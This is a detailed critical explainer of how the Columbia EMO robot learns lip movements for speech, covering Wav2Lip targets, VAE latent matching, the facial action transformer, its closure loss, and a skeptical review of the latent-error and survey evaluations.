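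The study depends on human video only through Wav2Lip, which learned from it. Prajwal and colleagues trained Wav2Lip only on the training portion of LRS2, about 29 hours of speech. Afouras, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, assembled this dataset from BBC programmes, including *Dragons' Den*, *Top Gear* and *Countryfile*. The about 47,000 training clips date from January 2010 to February 2016 and last just over two seconds on average. Software found the faces, lined up the sound with the lips, and rejected clips in which no visible face was speaking.

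Prajwal and colleagues used YouTube videos only to test the finished network. They ran it on dubbed films, live-translated speeches and other clips they had downloaded, and on LRS3, a related dataset of TED talks from YouTube.

EMO's speech did depend on hours of human video, but the footage was British television, and a different team had trained a network on it by 2020. The release may be a loose description of that training. It may also include details from the lab's previous project. Columbia Engineering wrote in its release about the 2024 version of the robot that the team ran videos of human facial expressions for it to observe frame by frame, but that training was for predicting people's expressions. A third possibility is that the team trained something on YouTube videos and left it out of the paper. Hu and colleagues don't mention retraining Wav2Lip or discuss what Heygem was trained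 on.

Lipson said in the 2026 release that EMO will improve the more it interacts with humans. But the networks that the Columbia team trained for the published system take only pictures of EMO and motor commands as input. Seeing more people talk would change how EMO moves its lips only if someone retrained the program that draws the target or added a network that learns from people.

### Why pixels and lip outlines fall short

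With a target frame and thousands of real frames, the simplest comparison is to subtract one picture from another, pixel by pixel, and add up the squared differences. This gives too little weight to the lips. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and Wav2Lip has made 4,000 pixels of skin around the mouth slightly too bright, by 5 levels. That adds 4,000 × 5² = 100,000 to the difference. Now suppose the target shows sealed lips for a *b*, and a real frame has a thin dark gap between the lips, 50 pixels in all, each off by 40 levels. The gap adds 50 × 40² = 80,000. The tint, which hardly anyone would notice, counts for more than the open mouth. (All these numbers are invented.)

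Another approach is to compare landmarks, the points that software places on a face image to mark the lips, eyes and outline. Skin tint does not affect landmarks, and a person can easily check them. But Hu and colleagues point out that they record only the contour of the lips. An open mouth can have the same contour whether the teeth are showing or hidden, so the software cannot use landmarks to choose between the two. The difference matters to a viewer, for instance in telling *f*, which is made with the lower lip against the upper teeth, from *a*.

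A second problem with landmarks arises on generated faces, where Prajwal and colleagues found that lip landmarks can be quite inaccurate. This was one reason they wanted a different way to measure lip sync. For EMO, such errors would affect every target frame, since all of them are generated. One of the Columbia team's baselines matched landmarks using a program called MediaPipe, and it followed the target much less closely than the team's own method.

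### Sixteen numbers for a face

Hu and colleagues instead use a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress each picture into 16 numbers, its latent vector, and compare those. The VAE's encoder turns a picture into a latent vector, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the picture from the vector alone. Even a small black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, so the encoder has to discard nearly everything and keep what is most useful for rebuilding the picture.

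Nobody decides what each of the 16 numbers should represent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the original and rebuilt pictures. This sort of pixel comparison gives lips too little weight, but it works better here because of how the team recorded the data. If the camera and background stay the same, the decoder can learn them once, leaving the 16 numbers free for whatever varies between frames, mostly the mouth and jaw. Sixteen numbers should be plenty for a mouth with ten degrees of freedom. The vector can also capture visible teeth if they affect the rebuilt picture enough.

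An ordinary autoencoder could rebuild pictures well and still be useless for measuring how similar they are. For example, it could represent the opening of the mouth with one number, using 0 for closed lips, 40 for slightly open lips and 1 for wide-open lips. The decoder could learn this code and rebuild all three faces, but a closed mouth would be numerically closer to a wide-open one than to a slightly open one.

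A VAE discourages such codes by adding randomness. For each of the 16 numbers, the encoder produces a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder receives a random draw from around the mean:

z = μ + σε

Here ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the decoder might get 0.43 one time and 0.58 another. It has to rebuild the same face from both, so nearby numbers come to represent similar faces.

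The encoder could escape this by shrinking σ almost to zero, or by spreading the means so far apart that the noise no longer matters. A second part of the training score, the Kullback-Leibler penalty, makes both expensive. It measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard Gaussian. For one number, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the mean to 3 with σ still at 1 raises it to 4.5, and shrinking σ to 0.1 with μ at 0 raises it to about 1.8. The total score is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and this penalty, so the encoder can still make either change when the rebuilt picture improves enough to offset the penalty. Hu and colleagues don't give the weights in the paper. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, different faces blur together, and if it is weighted too lightly, distances become unreliable again.

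### Real and synthesized frames in one space

The team first trained the VAE on the 20,000 real frames alone, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of those frames and 5,173 synthesized ones, which made up about a fifth of the total. At 30 frames per second, the synthesized frames would amount to just under three minutes of speech. If people make about ten speech sounds per second, that is about 1,700 sounds, or an average of 43 for each of the 40 sounds the team designed the mouth to cover. Common sounds would appear many more times than that, and rare ones perhaps only a few times.

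The second stage is there because synthesized frames differ from real ones in ways unrelated to lip shape. Prajwal and colleagues mention that the redrawn area can be slightly blurry or contain small flaws. An encoder trained only on real frames might encode a blurred lip edge as a lip in a different position, which would make the match wrong even if the synthesized mouth shape was correct.

Training on both kinds of frame doesn't completely solve the problem. The VAE might use one of its 16 numbers to record whether a frame is real or synthesized, since that helps the decoder rebuild the blur. That alone wouldn't affect which frame matches. If the number is 0 for every real frame and 2 for every synthesized one, it adds 2² = 4 to every squared distance between the two groups, so the closest real frame stays the closest. But if the blur also changes the numbers that describe the lips, some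 real frames will measure as closer to the target than their lip shapes justify.

Hu and colleagues wanted the fine-tuned network to produce vectors close to those of the first-stage VAE, so that synthesized frames would fit into a space learned from real faces. It isn't clear whether they trained the network to do this or only checked it afterwards. They describe minimizing the distance between the vectors as an objective, but their description of the training score includes only the reconstruction error and the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

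### Finding the closest real frame

Once both kinds of picture have latent vectors, the comparison is simple. Call the vector of a synthesized frame L′_t and the vector of real frame number i L_i. The software computes the Euclidean distance between them, which is the ordinary straight-line distance extended to 16 dimensions, and picks the real frame with the smallest one:

i* = arg min_i ‖L′_t − L_i‖₂

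It then looks up the command that the computer sent when the camera took frame i*, and saves it as a "speech-relevant" command.

This small example has three real frames, two numbers per vector and a face with two motors. The values are invented. The target frame has the vector (0.7, 0.4).

| Real frame | Latent vector | Corner motor | Jaw motor | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, lips closed | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.63 |
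| 2, half open | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 3, wide open | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The distance for frame 2 is √((0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.3)²) = √0.05, or about 0.22. This is the smallest of the three distances, so the software saves the command (0.4, 0.5).

Comparing all 5,173 of EMO's synthesized frames with 20,000 real ones takes about 103 million distance calculations, which is a small job for a modern computer.

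Matching each frame separately can make the commands jump. Suppose the next target frame is (0.6, 0.7), a small change from the last one. The distances are now 0.71, 0.50 and 0.36, so the software switches to frame 3 and the jaw command jumps from 0.5 to 1. With 20,000 frames, the jumps would usually be smaller but would still occur. The software may also alternate from frame to frame between two quite different commands that make nearly the same face, even though the target face barely changes. So when EMO speaks, a separate network, the facial action transformer (FAT), produces the commands and smooths the movement.

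### Four rounds toward speech

Even the best match in a set of random faces may be poor, so Hu and colleagues repeated the matching, adding Gaussian noise for variety. They count the original babbling as round 0 and report satisfactory results after four more rounds.

The researchers say only that they added the noise to "the data", which could mean more than one thing. If they added it to the stored pictures or vectors, the software would sometimes pick a different frame, but never a face that the camera hadn't already recorded. It would be more useful to add noise to the saved commands, have the robot carry them out and record the new faces. That would also fit their statement that each round refined the dataset.

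In the example, the saved command was (0.4, 0.5). Adding noise might give (0.45, 0.41), (0.33, 0.56) and (0.38, 0.46). The robot makes these three faces, and the camera records them. If one face has the vector (0.75, 0.35), its distance to the target is 0.07, a third of the previous distance. The next round can start from the command that produced that face. Engineers often search this way, repeatedly making small changes to the best attempt so far, when they can test a solution but can't calculate one.

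Adding random noise to a face that is already close to the target is far more efficient than waiting for babbling to produce a match by chance. In the earlier estimate, for example, the lip seal needed six motors in position at once. If babbling has produced a face with five in position and the sixth just short, noise will push the sixth in the right direction about half the time. It will also disturb the other five, so not every attempt will bring the face closer to the target, but a few dozen attempts will have a good chance of producing an improvement.

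With very little noise, the new faces are almost copies of the old ones and progress is slow, but too much turns the search back into babbling. The search can also get stuck. If the closest frame in the first round is a grimace whose vector happens to be near the target's, small changes to its command may only produce similar grimaces, while the right face lies in an unexplored part of the motor range. Hu and colleagues don't give the amount of noise, how many commands they tried in each round or how much the distances fell, so it is hard to tell how much the rounds contributed and whether a fifth round would have helped.

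### When there is no good match

The matching rule always selects a frame. If the target in the example had been (3, 3), far from all three real frames, the software would still have chosen frame 3, at a distance of about 3.3. Hu and colleagues don't mention a cutoff beyond which the software rejects a match.

A large distance can have two causes. The face may be able to make the shape but not have made it in the recordings, in which case more babbling or another round should help. Or the face may be unable to make it at all. Wav2Lip was trained on people, who have tongues and flexible lips, and its training included nothing about what EMO's motors can do. For the *th* in "think", it might draw the tip of a tongue between the teeth, which EMO can't reproduce with any amount of babbling because it has no motor for a tongue. The distance alone doesn't show which cause applies. If several rounds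 of noise fail to reduce it, a mechanical limit becomes more likely, though the search may just be stuck.

A small distance doesn't always mean a good match either. The Euclidean distance treats all 16 numbers alike, but viewers care far more about some differences than others. A mouth with a one-millimetre gap may be very close to a sealed mouth in the latent space and still look wrong when the robot makes a *b* sound. One improvement Hu and colleagues want is a better loss function (the score that a network learns to minimize) that captures the kind of match "that matters most to humans".

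The last difficulty is the robot's speed. A synthesized mouth can be closed in one frame and wide open in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. EMO may be able to match both frames very well and still be too slow to get from one to the other.

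## How a target image becomes motor commands

When EMO speaks, the facial action transformer (FAT) replaces the frame-by-frame lookup, which produces jumpy commands. FAT is the inverse model at the centre of EMO's self-model, and Hu and colleagues call it the "Robot Inverse Transformer" in one caption. The 2024 version of the robot already had a network that did this job. *Human-robot facial coexpression* calls that network a "learned inverse kinematic facial self-model".

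### Two past commands and two target frames

A transformer is a neural network for sequences. It combines each item with the others, using weights that it computes from the items themselves. The FAT has two halves:

- The encoder takes the two most recent motor commands, A_(t−2) and A_(t−1).
- The decoder takes the encoder's output and two latent vectors from the target video, L_t for the current frame and L_(t+1) for the next. It returns two commands, A_t and A_(t+1).

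If a command has ten numbers, one for each degree of freedom in the mouth, the network takes 52 numbers (2 × 10 + 2 × 16) as input and outputs 20. None of the 52 inputs describes sound or text. Audio affects the FAT's input only through the mouth that Wav2Lip generates, although the study's abstract describes the robot as inferring lip movements "directly from speech audio".

The network also marks each item's place in the sequence by adding a set of numbers called a positional embedding. Suppose the jaw's position runs from 0 for wide open to 1 for closed. Without the embedding, the network couldn't distinguish 0.4 followed by 0.6, where the jaw is closing, from 0.6 followed by 0.4, where it is opening.

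Hu and colleagues don't say whether the robot carries out both commands before the network runs again, or only the first. If it carries out both, the end of one pair may not quite match the start of the next, which would cause a small jerk every second frame.

### Why several commands give the same face

EMO can hold its mouth 10 mm open with the jaw low and the lower lip raised, or with the jaw higher and the lip relaxed. The chin sits at a different height in pictures of the two poses, but 16 numbers may not preserve the difference. Pushing a mouth corner slightly forward can also be nearly invisible from the front.

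*Feed-forward networks as internal models* (Hoffmann, 2005) describes an old problem for inverse models trained on motor babbling, a method called "direct inverse modeling". If several commands lead to the same result, the network averages them, and the average may be a bad command.

Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, showed how far a network can miss when it averages several valid solutions. He simulated an arm with three joints and a total length of 2.5 units, and trained a network on 1,000 pairs of hand positions and joint angles. The arm can reach most points with its elbow bent either way, but averaging the joint angles of the two poses gives a straighter arm that overshoots. The network's root-mean-square error was 1.211 units, nearly half the length of the arm. A method that picked one of the solutions had an error of 0.134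 units.

Averaging is probably less of a problem for EMO's mouth, because jaw and lip positions halfway between the two solutions above would still leave it about 10 mm open. Jitter is a likelier problem, since separate lookups can give jaw positions of, say, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 for a target that hardly changes.

Past commands help because they show which solution the robot is already using. The network learns from recordings of continuous movement that if the last two jaw positions were both 0.6, the next is much more likely to be 0.6 than 0.4. The two positions also indicate the jaw's speed. The second target frame shows where the face has to go next, so the network can output a pair of commands that fits both frames. Hu and colleagues say these consecutive frames avoid the jitter of a "discrete inverse model", which treats each picture separately. Chen and colleagues trained that kind of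 model for Eva 2.0, mapping one image to one command.

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of robot control, Kadam and Parsa (2026) warn that networks trained on long histories can pick up cues that don't cause the right action. In a smooth recording, repeating the last command rarely produces a large error. If the jaw takes ten frames to close, each repeated command is off by only 0.1. A network that relied too heavily on repetition would move smoothly but late. A history of two commands reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the last command is also the best single predictor of the next.

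There are other ways to handle the problem that several commands can produce the same face. Hoffmann describes a 1992 proposal by Jordan and Rumelhart to train a forward model first, connect the inverse model to it, and judge the inverse model by the predicted result instead of the command. Any command predicted to give the right face then counts as correct. For the robot Pengrui, Chen and colleagues paired an inverse network for 22 actuators with a decoder that predicts the expression from the commands. Morpheus uses no inverse network. Zhang and colleagues trained a forward model of 26 of its motors, and their software adjusts the commands until the predicted face matches the desired one.

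The FAT has no forward model attached. It is trained to reproduce the recorded command, even when another command would produce the same face.

### Training forwards and backwards

The data page by Hu and colleagues lists the real pictures and commands as the FAT's training data, and the synthesized videos as its input. The network was trained on faces EMO had made and was then given faces Wav2Lip had generated, so it mattered that the autoencoder put both kinds of picture in one latent space.

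Each training example contains four successive commands and the latent vectors of the last two frames. The network receives the first two commands and both vectors, and must predict the last two commands. During speech there are no recorded commands, so the encoder presumably receives the network's own earlier output. An error in one command can then affect the next, though the network can use each new target frame to correct it.

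The team doubled the 20,000 real frames to 40,000 by adding a copy of them in reverse order. The copy contains no new faces, but it balances the directions of movement, because a closing mouth played backwards is an opening mouth. This is useful for a network that has to both seal the lips and release them.

Reversing the recordings is more of a problem if the skin trails the motors. Suppose it trails by one frame and the jaw moves 0.2 per frame. When the picture shows the jaw at 0.6, the command is already 0.8 if the jaw is closing, or 0.4 if it is opening. Played backwards, the opening movement looks like a closing one, but the picture is now ahead of the command, which can't happen on the real face. The past commands may help the network distinguish reversed movements from real ones, but half of its examples would still have the wrong timing unless the team had first corrected for the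 lag.

### The closure loss

The training score has two parts:

total loss = mean absolute error + λ × closure loss

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the predicted and recorded motor positions, whichever way the prediction is wrong. The closure loss is an extra penalty that Hu and colleagues added for *b*, *p* and *m*, because viewers easily notice lips that don't quite meet. With Â for a predicted position and A for the recorded one, it is the sum over all frames of

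k0·max(0, Â0 − A0) + k1·max(0, A1 − Â1) + k2·max(0, A4 − Â4)

Motor 0 moves the upper lip, motor 1 the lower lip and motor 4 the jaw. The constants k0, k1 and k2 weight their respective terms, and λ weights the whole penalty. The expression max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so each term penalizes errors in one direction only. Hu and colleagues don't say whether a higher motor value means a higher position, but the signs in the formula make sense if it does. In that case, the formula penalizes an upper lip that is too high and a lower lip or jaw that is too low, all of which leave the mouth too open.

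Here is one frame of an *m*, with invented numbers and k0, k1 and k2 all set to 1. The two predictions are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

| Motor | Recorded position | Loose prediction | Penalty | Tight prediction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip (0) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lower lip (1) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Jaw (4) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0 |
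| Total | | | 0.14 | | 0 |

The mean absolute error over these three motors is about 0.047 for both predictions. If λ is 0.5, the loose prediction scores 0.047 + 0.07 = 0.117 and the tight one stays at 0.047.

The penalty changes what the network predicts when its input is ambiguous. Suppose the network can't distinguish three equally common examples, with the jaw at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 (fully closed). Under mean absolute error alone, the best prediction is the middle value, 0.9, with a total error of 0.2. If the closure loss triples every error on the open side, predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 for the example at 0.8 and 0.3 for the one at 1.0, or 0.4 in total. Predicting 1.0 gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so closing the jaw completely produces the lower loss.

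Hu and colleagues write that the penalty emphasizes closure "in key frames", but the printed formula doesn't identify those frames. The penalty applies to an open *a* as much as to an *m*, and the network has no label for the sound. As written, the formula favors a slightly more closed mouth throughout the performance. That is probably a good trade-off, since few viewers would notice an *a* that is a millimetre too narrow.

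The formula covers only three motors, although the upper lip alone has three degrees of freedom and the corners help to seal the mouth. It also compares predicted commands with recorded ones, without checking whether the lips touch. If the best recorded attempt at a seal left a gap, the network can reproduce that attempt exactly and have zero closure loss even though the gap remains.

### "Mama", from text to motors

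Hu and colleagues tested single words before sentences, and "mama" was among the harder ones. If the word lasts 0.6 seconds and the video has 30 frames per second, the word spans 18 frames.

1. A text-to-speech program turns the written word into a sound file.
2. Wav2Lip produces 18 target frames to fit the sound. The lips are closed for the first *m*, open for the *a*, closed again and open again.
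3. The autoencoder turns the frames into 18 latent vectors, or 288 numbers for the whole word.
4. The FAT goes through these vectors in order and returns the motor commands.
5. The motors carry out the commands while the speaker plays the sound.

The FAT has to change its commands most at the second *m*. Suppose the lips are halfway closed in frame 10 and sealed in frame 11. The encoder gets the commands for frames 8 and 9, which put the jaw at 0.40 and 0.45. The decoder gets the vectors for frames 10 and 11. The network might then return jaw positions of 0.70 and 0.95, along with positions for the lips and corners. A few frames later, the target shows an open mouth again, so the jaw has to reverse.

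Hu and colleagues say that past commands let the network anticipate lip closures. I doubt they help much. The commands for the first "ma" don't indicate whether a second one is coming, whereas the next target frame shows the lips closing.

The FAT looks only one frame, or 33 milliseconds, ahead. Hu and colleagues say people start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound, or roughly two to nine frames. Any earlier lip movement must already be in the video, and for an *m* at the start of a word there may be no earlier video unless the sound file begins with silence. The team proposes adding a module trained on aligned sound, video and motor data to reduce the remaining mismatch.

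The look-ahead also requires the video to stay at least one frame ahead of the motors. That is easy when the text is known in advance. In a conversation, EMO can't begin its answer until other programs have produced the sound and at least the first frames of video, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes.

### When the skin wears out

The paper describes no camera that monitors the lips while EMO speaks. The cameras in its eyes point at other people, and the FAT's encoder receives the commands the computer sent, not the positions the lips reached. Engineers call this open-loop control, which is fast and simple and works as long as a command keeps producing the face it produced in the recordings.

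Silicone skin may not always respond to the same motor command in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that the movement of soft skin depends on the material and where it is attached. If repeated stretching left EMO's skin slack, a linkage that used to lower the upper lip by 5 mm might lower it by only 4 mm, leaving a 1 mm gap between the lips at every *m*. The error wouldn't grow from word to word, but the system wouldn't correct it either, because it doesn't measure the gap.

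A new skin could cause a larger change because someone has to glue its connectors in place by hand, and a connector 2 mm too high would shift the part of the lip it attaches to. Wav2Lip would also still be redrawing footage of the old skin.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the babbling and retrain the FAT, and this should take less manual work than retuning a table. A short recording might be enough to adjust the existing network, though Hu and colleagues don't report trying this. If the new skin looked different, the autoencoder would need retraining too.

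The lab can already detect the problem by filming the robot and comparing the latent vectors of the real and synthesized videos, as it did in its tests. Repeating that comparison every week on the same sentence would show whether the match was getting worse. Correcting the lips during a single *m* would be much harder, because the sound may end before a camera and a computer can respond.

### Did the robot learn without rules?

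Columbia Engineering says EMO acquired its ability "through observational learning rather than via rules", and Live Science repeats that it works "without pre-defined rules". The paper makes a narrower claim, that the method needs no predefined movements. People still specified a good deal:

- **The face.** The designers chose the motors and linkages with a table of mouth shapes in mind.
- **The recordings.** Somebody set the range of the random commands, and the team steered the later rounds toward speech.
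- **The target.** The team chose Wav2Lip to decide what a mouth should look like for each sound.
- **The comparison.** People decided on 16 numbers per picture and on straight-line distance as the measure of similarity.
- **The time window.** The FAT gets two past commands and two target frames because its designers gave it that many.
- **The closure loss.** Its authors identified three motors by number, the direction in which each one closes the mouth, and the weight of each error.

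Most of these are ordinary engineering choices, like those in every learning system. The closure loss differs because it contains knowledge about speech. Its designers knew that *b*, *p* and *m* need full lip contact and that viewers notice when it is missing, so they wrote this into the training score as a formula for particular motors. I would call that a rule, though it applies during training instead of during speech, and the network still has to work out the actual positions.

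EMO's closure loss involves some hand work, but much less than Li and colleagues needed for their Mandarin visemes and motor weights. It has three constants and a scaling factor, which stay the same for every word. The paper's claim that nobody wrote down a mouth shape for "mama" is therefore correct, but the press release's claim that there were no rules at all is not.

### The "vision-to-action" label

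Columbia Engineering's release says the robot learned to move its motors to get particular facial appearances, "an approach called a 'vision-to-action' language model (VLA)". The paper doesn't use that term, but Live Science adopted it and reported the survey results as a win for "the VLA model".

In robotics, VLA normally stands for vision-language-action. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA model as a system that requires both visual observations and natural-language instructions, and directly generates control commands. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind. Its developers took a large network already trained on pictures and text from the web, and trained it further to write robot movements as if they were words. RT-2's largest version has 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in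 a network), while most recent models have 3 to 7 billion.

The FAT meets only the last condition. It receives no instructions such as "pick up the cup". Text enters EMO's pipeline as words to pronounce, and it is turned into sound and then pictures before the FAT receives anything. Those pictures show a face the robot should make, whereas a VLA's observations are camera images of the scene in front of the robot. The FAT also learned from 20,000 frames of one face, rather than starting out as a network trained on the web.

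Like the FAT, many VLAs predict several future commands at once, which Kadam and Parsa call action chunking. They say chunking keeps small errors from building up but can make a robot jerk when it switches from one chunk to the next. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, produces 16 commands at a time, while the FAT produces two.

"Vision-to-action" fairly describes a network that turns a picture of a face into motor commands. "Language model" is misleading because it suggests that the network moving EMO's lips understands the words to some degree.

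## How well the learned lip movements match speech

The Columbia team tested EMO's speech in two main ways. They measured how closely the robot's lips followed the target video, and they asked 1,300 people to choose between three versions of the robot's performance. Both tests used the same three English passages, which ChatGPT wrote in the voice of a robot. Hu and colleagues call each passage a sentence, though the three contain nine sentences in total. Together, the passages last 1,473 frames, or about 49 seconds at 30 frames per second.

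### The latent-error test

The software turned each picture of the real face and the matching frame of the synthesized video into latent vectors. The latent error is the mean squared difference between the two vectors, so a lower error means a closer match. The table gives the average over all frames.

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
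| EMO's method, shifted by 0.033 s | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| EMO's method, shifted by 0.5 s | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Landmark matching | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random selection | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Loudness-driven jaw | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

Two of the five baselines are EMO's own performance with the timing spoiled. The shift of 0.033 seconds is a single frame, and it tests how sensitive the score is to small timing errors. The error rises to between 3.5 and 4.8 times its original value. The half-second shift shows what good lip shapes score at the wrong moment. (In their discussion, Hu and colleagues twice call the smaller shift 0.33 seconds, which is probably a slip.)

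Randomly selecting recorded commands gives a baseline error for lip movements that are not synchronized with speech. The error of EMO's method is 2 to 3% of that baseline.

The other two baselines, landmark matching and a loudness-driven jaw, are real alternatives to EMO's method. Landmark matching plays the command from the recorded frame whose lip landmarks are closest to the target's, which tests whether lip outlines are enough. The loudness-driven jaw represents the simple method many talking robots use. Even its best frame scored 0.156, worse than the 0.054 of EMO's worst frame. Landmark matching was more erratic. Its best frame scored 0.011, which was better than EMO's average, but its worst scored 1.48.

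None of the baselines was another lab's complete system, although Nautilus wrote that EMO's method "outperformed other systems designed for similar uses". The team also didn't compare EMO with a phoneme table, the kind of rule-based method the paper spends the most space criticizing, so the test can't show that learning beats carefully written rules.

### How much a low error proves

EMO's method also uses the encoder that produces the latent vectors. It selects the speech-relevant commands by the distances between these vectors, and it uses the vectors as the FAT's targets. The landmark and loudness methods don't use the encoder. If the encoder discards a detail, such as a one-millimetre gap between the lips, that detail affects neither the robot's commands nor the score. The score also doesn't reflect mistakes in Wav2Lip's target video.

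Other teams have compared a robot's lips directly with the sound. *SingingBot* and Zhang and colleagues both used a separate network that measures the mismatch between the audio and the lips in the video, without a target video. In the *SingingBot* test, this measure ranked four methods in the same order as lip-sync ratings from 40 viewers. A similar network helped to train Wav2Lip, so the measure might be biased toward a robot that copies Wav2Lip's mouth movements, but it would still be a more independent test of EMO than EMO's own encoder.

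The baselines are also easier to beat than they look. The half-second shift compares mouth shapes half a second apart in the same speech, giving an error of about 0.30 to 0.36. If shapes that far apart are unrelated, a face frozen in the average mouth shape would have roughly half that error, or 0.15 to 0.18. For example, if a number is randomly 1 or −1, the average squared difference between two draws is 2, but the squared difference between each draw and the average of 0 is only 1. By this estimate, a motionless face would have beaten every baseline except the one-frame shift. EMO's error would still be less than a tenth of the motionless face's, so it reflects real tracking of the target.

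It is less clear which part of the method produced this result. Unlike EMO's method, landmark matching compares outlines instead of latent vectors and has no FAT to smooth the commands. Testing the nearest-vector lookup that the team used to refine the training data would have separated the effects of these two differences, but the team doesn't list it among the baselines.

The lookup might have scored about as well as the FAT, because it picks frames by the same kind of distance that the test measures. The FAT's main benefit would then be smoother movement, which the latent error doesn't capture because it treats each frame separately. Li and colleagues show that movement can match a human's more closely while becoming less smooth. When they replaced static mouth shapes with moving ones but didn't blend them, the correlation with a human jaw rose from 0.155 to 0.443. The average jerk, which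 measures how abruptly acceleration changes, also rose, from 11.6 to 20.8, compared with 1.8 for the human speakers. Hu and colleagues describe EMO's movement as smooth but give no such measurement.

### What 1,300 people chose

For the survey, the team cut the three passages into 13 clips of 2 to 7 seconds. They recruited 1,300 online workers through Amazon's SageMaker service, and each worker judged one clip, so every clip had 100 judges. A synthesized reference video of EMO's face appeared at the top of the screen, above three videos of the physical robot, one for each method in the table. Every video repeated its clip five times, and workers could replay it before they answered.

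| Method | Choices | Share | Range across clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 812 | 62.5% | 54–72% |
| Loudness-driven jaw | 301 | 23.2% | 18–35% |
| Landmark matching | 187 | 14.4% | 8–21% |

Random choices would have given each method about 433 votes, and the actual result is far outside what chance would produce. EMO's method also came first in all 13 clips. Careless workers probably didn't create this lead, because clicks spread evenly over the three videos would pull each method's share toward a third. This assumes the team shuffled the videos' positions, which the paper doesn't mention.

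The study gives two versions of the survey question. According to the text, participants had to pick the performance that most closely matched the reference video, but according to a screenshot's caption, they had to pick the one whose lips were most accurately synchronized with the audio. People could answer the first version with the sound off. If they mostly compared the images, the survey repeats the latent-error test with human judges and also depends on a synthesized target.

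EMO's method was the clear favorite among both men and women, but men chose it more often. It got 426 of the men's 595 choices (72%) and 384 of the women's 703 (55%). The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and nothing else in the study explains it. Hu and colleagues report these counts without discussing them.

The differences between clips may be due to chance. With 100 judges per clip, a share of about 62% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the 13 shares vary roughly as much as chance alone would produce. Hu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the variation to speech sounds. They report an average of 67.6% for five clips rich in lip closures and rounded vowels, and 57.4% for five with fricatives (hissing sounds such as *f* and *s*) and open vowels.

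Those two groups are the five clips with the highest shares and the five with the lowest. The team's lists of sounds in each clip don't separate them. Clips 10 and 13 have identical lists (sounds made with both lips, sounds made with lip and teeth, and fricatives), yet one is in the low group at 60% and the other is in the high group at 72%. The team gives clip 3 as an example of frequent closures, but its list includes no sounds made with both lips. The survey supports a general preference for EMO's method, but it is too small to show which sounds the method handles best.

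Hu and colleagues write that no established measure of lip-movement quality exists, and that they used the survey to find out whether their method improves on simpler ones, rather than to prove that it reaches some level of realism. They added the reference because people without robotics experience gave inconsistent answers when they judged a robot's face on its own. They don't regard the reference as a perfect standard, and they suggest further tests with expert judges or without a reference.

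They also say that no earlier research on robot lip motion had reported human studies. This is wrong, because in a 2012 paper they cite, Ishi and colleagues had viewers rate the lip movements of two robots.

Survey participants chose between three videos, which can't show that any of them looks natural. The survey included no video of a person speaking and no question about eeriness, so it gives no direct evidence about the uncanny valley. Lipson told The Debrief that EMO is "far from perfect" but may be on the path to crossing the valley. Crossing it depends on more than the lips. When Zhang and colleagues had 100 people rate conversations with the team's own robots, a version that moved only the mouth did worse than one that moved the whole face and neck. They concluded that lip synchronization alone can't explain realism.

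### Where the score and the viewers disagree

Landmark matching had a much lower latent error than the loudness-driven jaw, but viewers preferred the jaw, choosing it 301 times and landmark matching 187 times. The jaw was ahead in 12 of the 13 clips and tied in the other. The survey recorded only first choices, so it doesn't show how the 812 people who picked EMO's method would have ranked the other two. Among the remaining 488, the preference for the jaw is too large to be chance.

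The most likely reason is jitter. Landmark matching chooses each frame separately, so the lips can jump up to 30 times a second. A jaw that follows loudness makes the wrong shapes, but it opens and closes roughly in time with the syllables. Viewers see the flicker, but the latent error doesn't capture it because it averages the errors of single frames regardless of their order.

Hu and colleagues instead blame the missing information about teeth. That could well be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why people preferred a method that ignores lip shape.

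Both the score and viewers' preferences show a large gap between EMO's method and the rest. Their rankings otherwise differ, so a small difference in the score, such as between errors of 0.014 and 0.012, is a poor guide to which method people would prefer.

### Eleven languages

The team also had EMO speak English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. They computed the latent error for one sentence in each language, plus a second English recording in an older man's voice. The average error for every other language fell within the error bars of the first English recording, which used a female voice. The error varied slightly more for Russian and Chinese than for the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the system generalizes well and that training mostly on one language can be enough.

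This test is easy to pass because the error bars show the standard deviation over frames, which measures how much individual frames vary, not how precisely the team knows a language's average error. In the main test, the second passage had a mean error of 0.0118 and a standard deviation of 0.0059. With error bars that wide, a language could have an error 50% higher than English and still count as within range.

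With only one sentence per language, a slightly higher average error for Russian might also come from that particular sentence or the voice that read it, rather than from the language. Even the three English passages differ by up to 19% in their average error.

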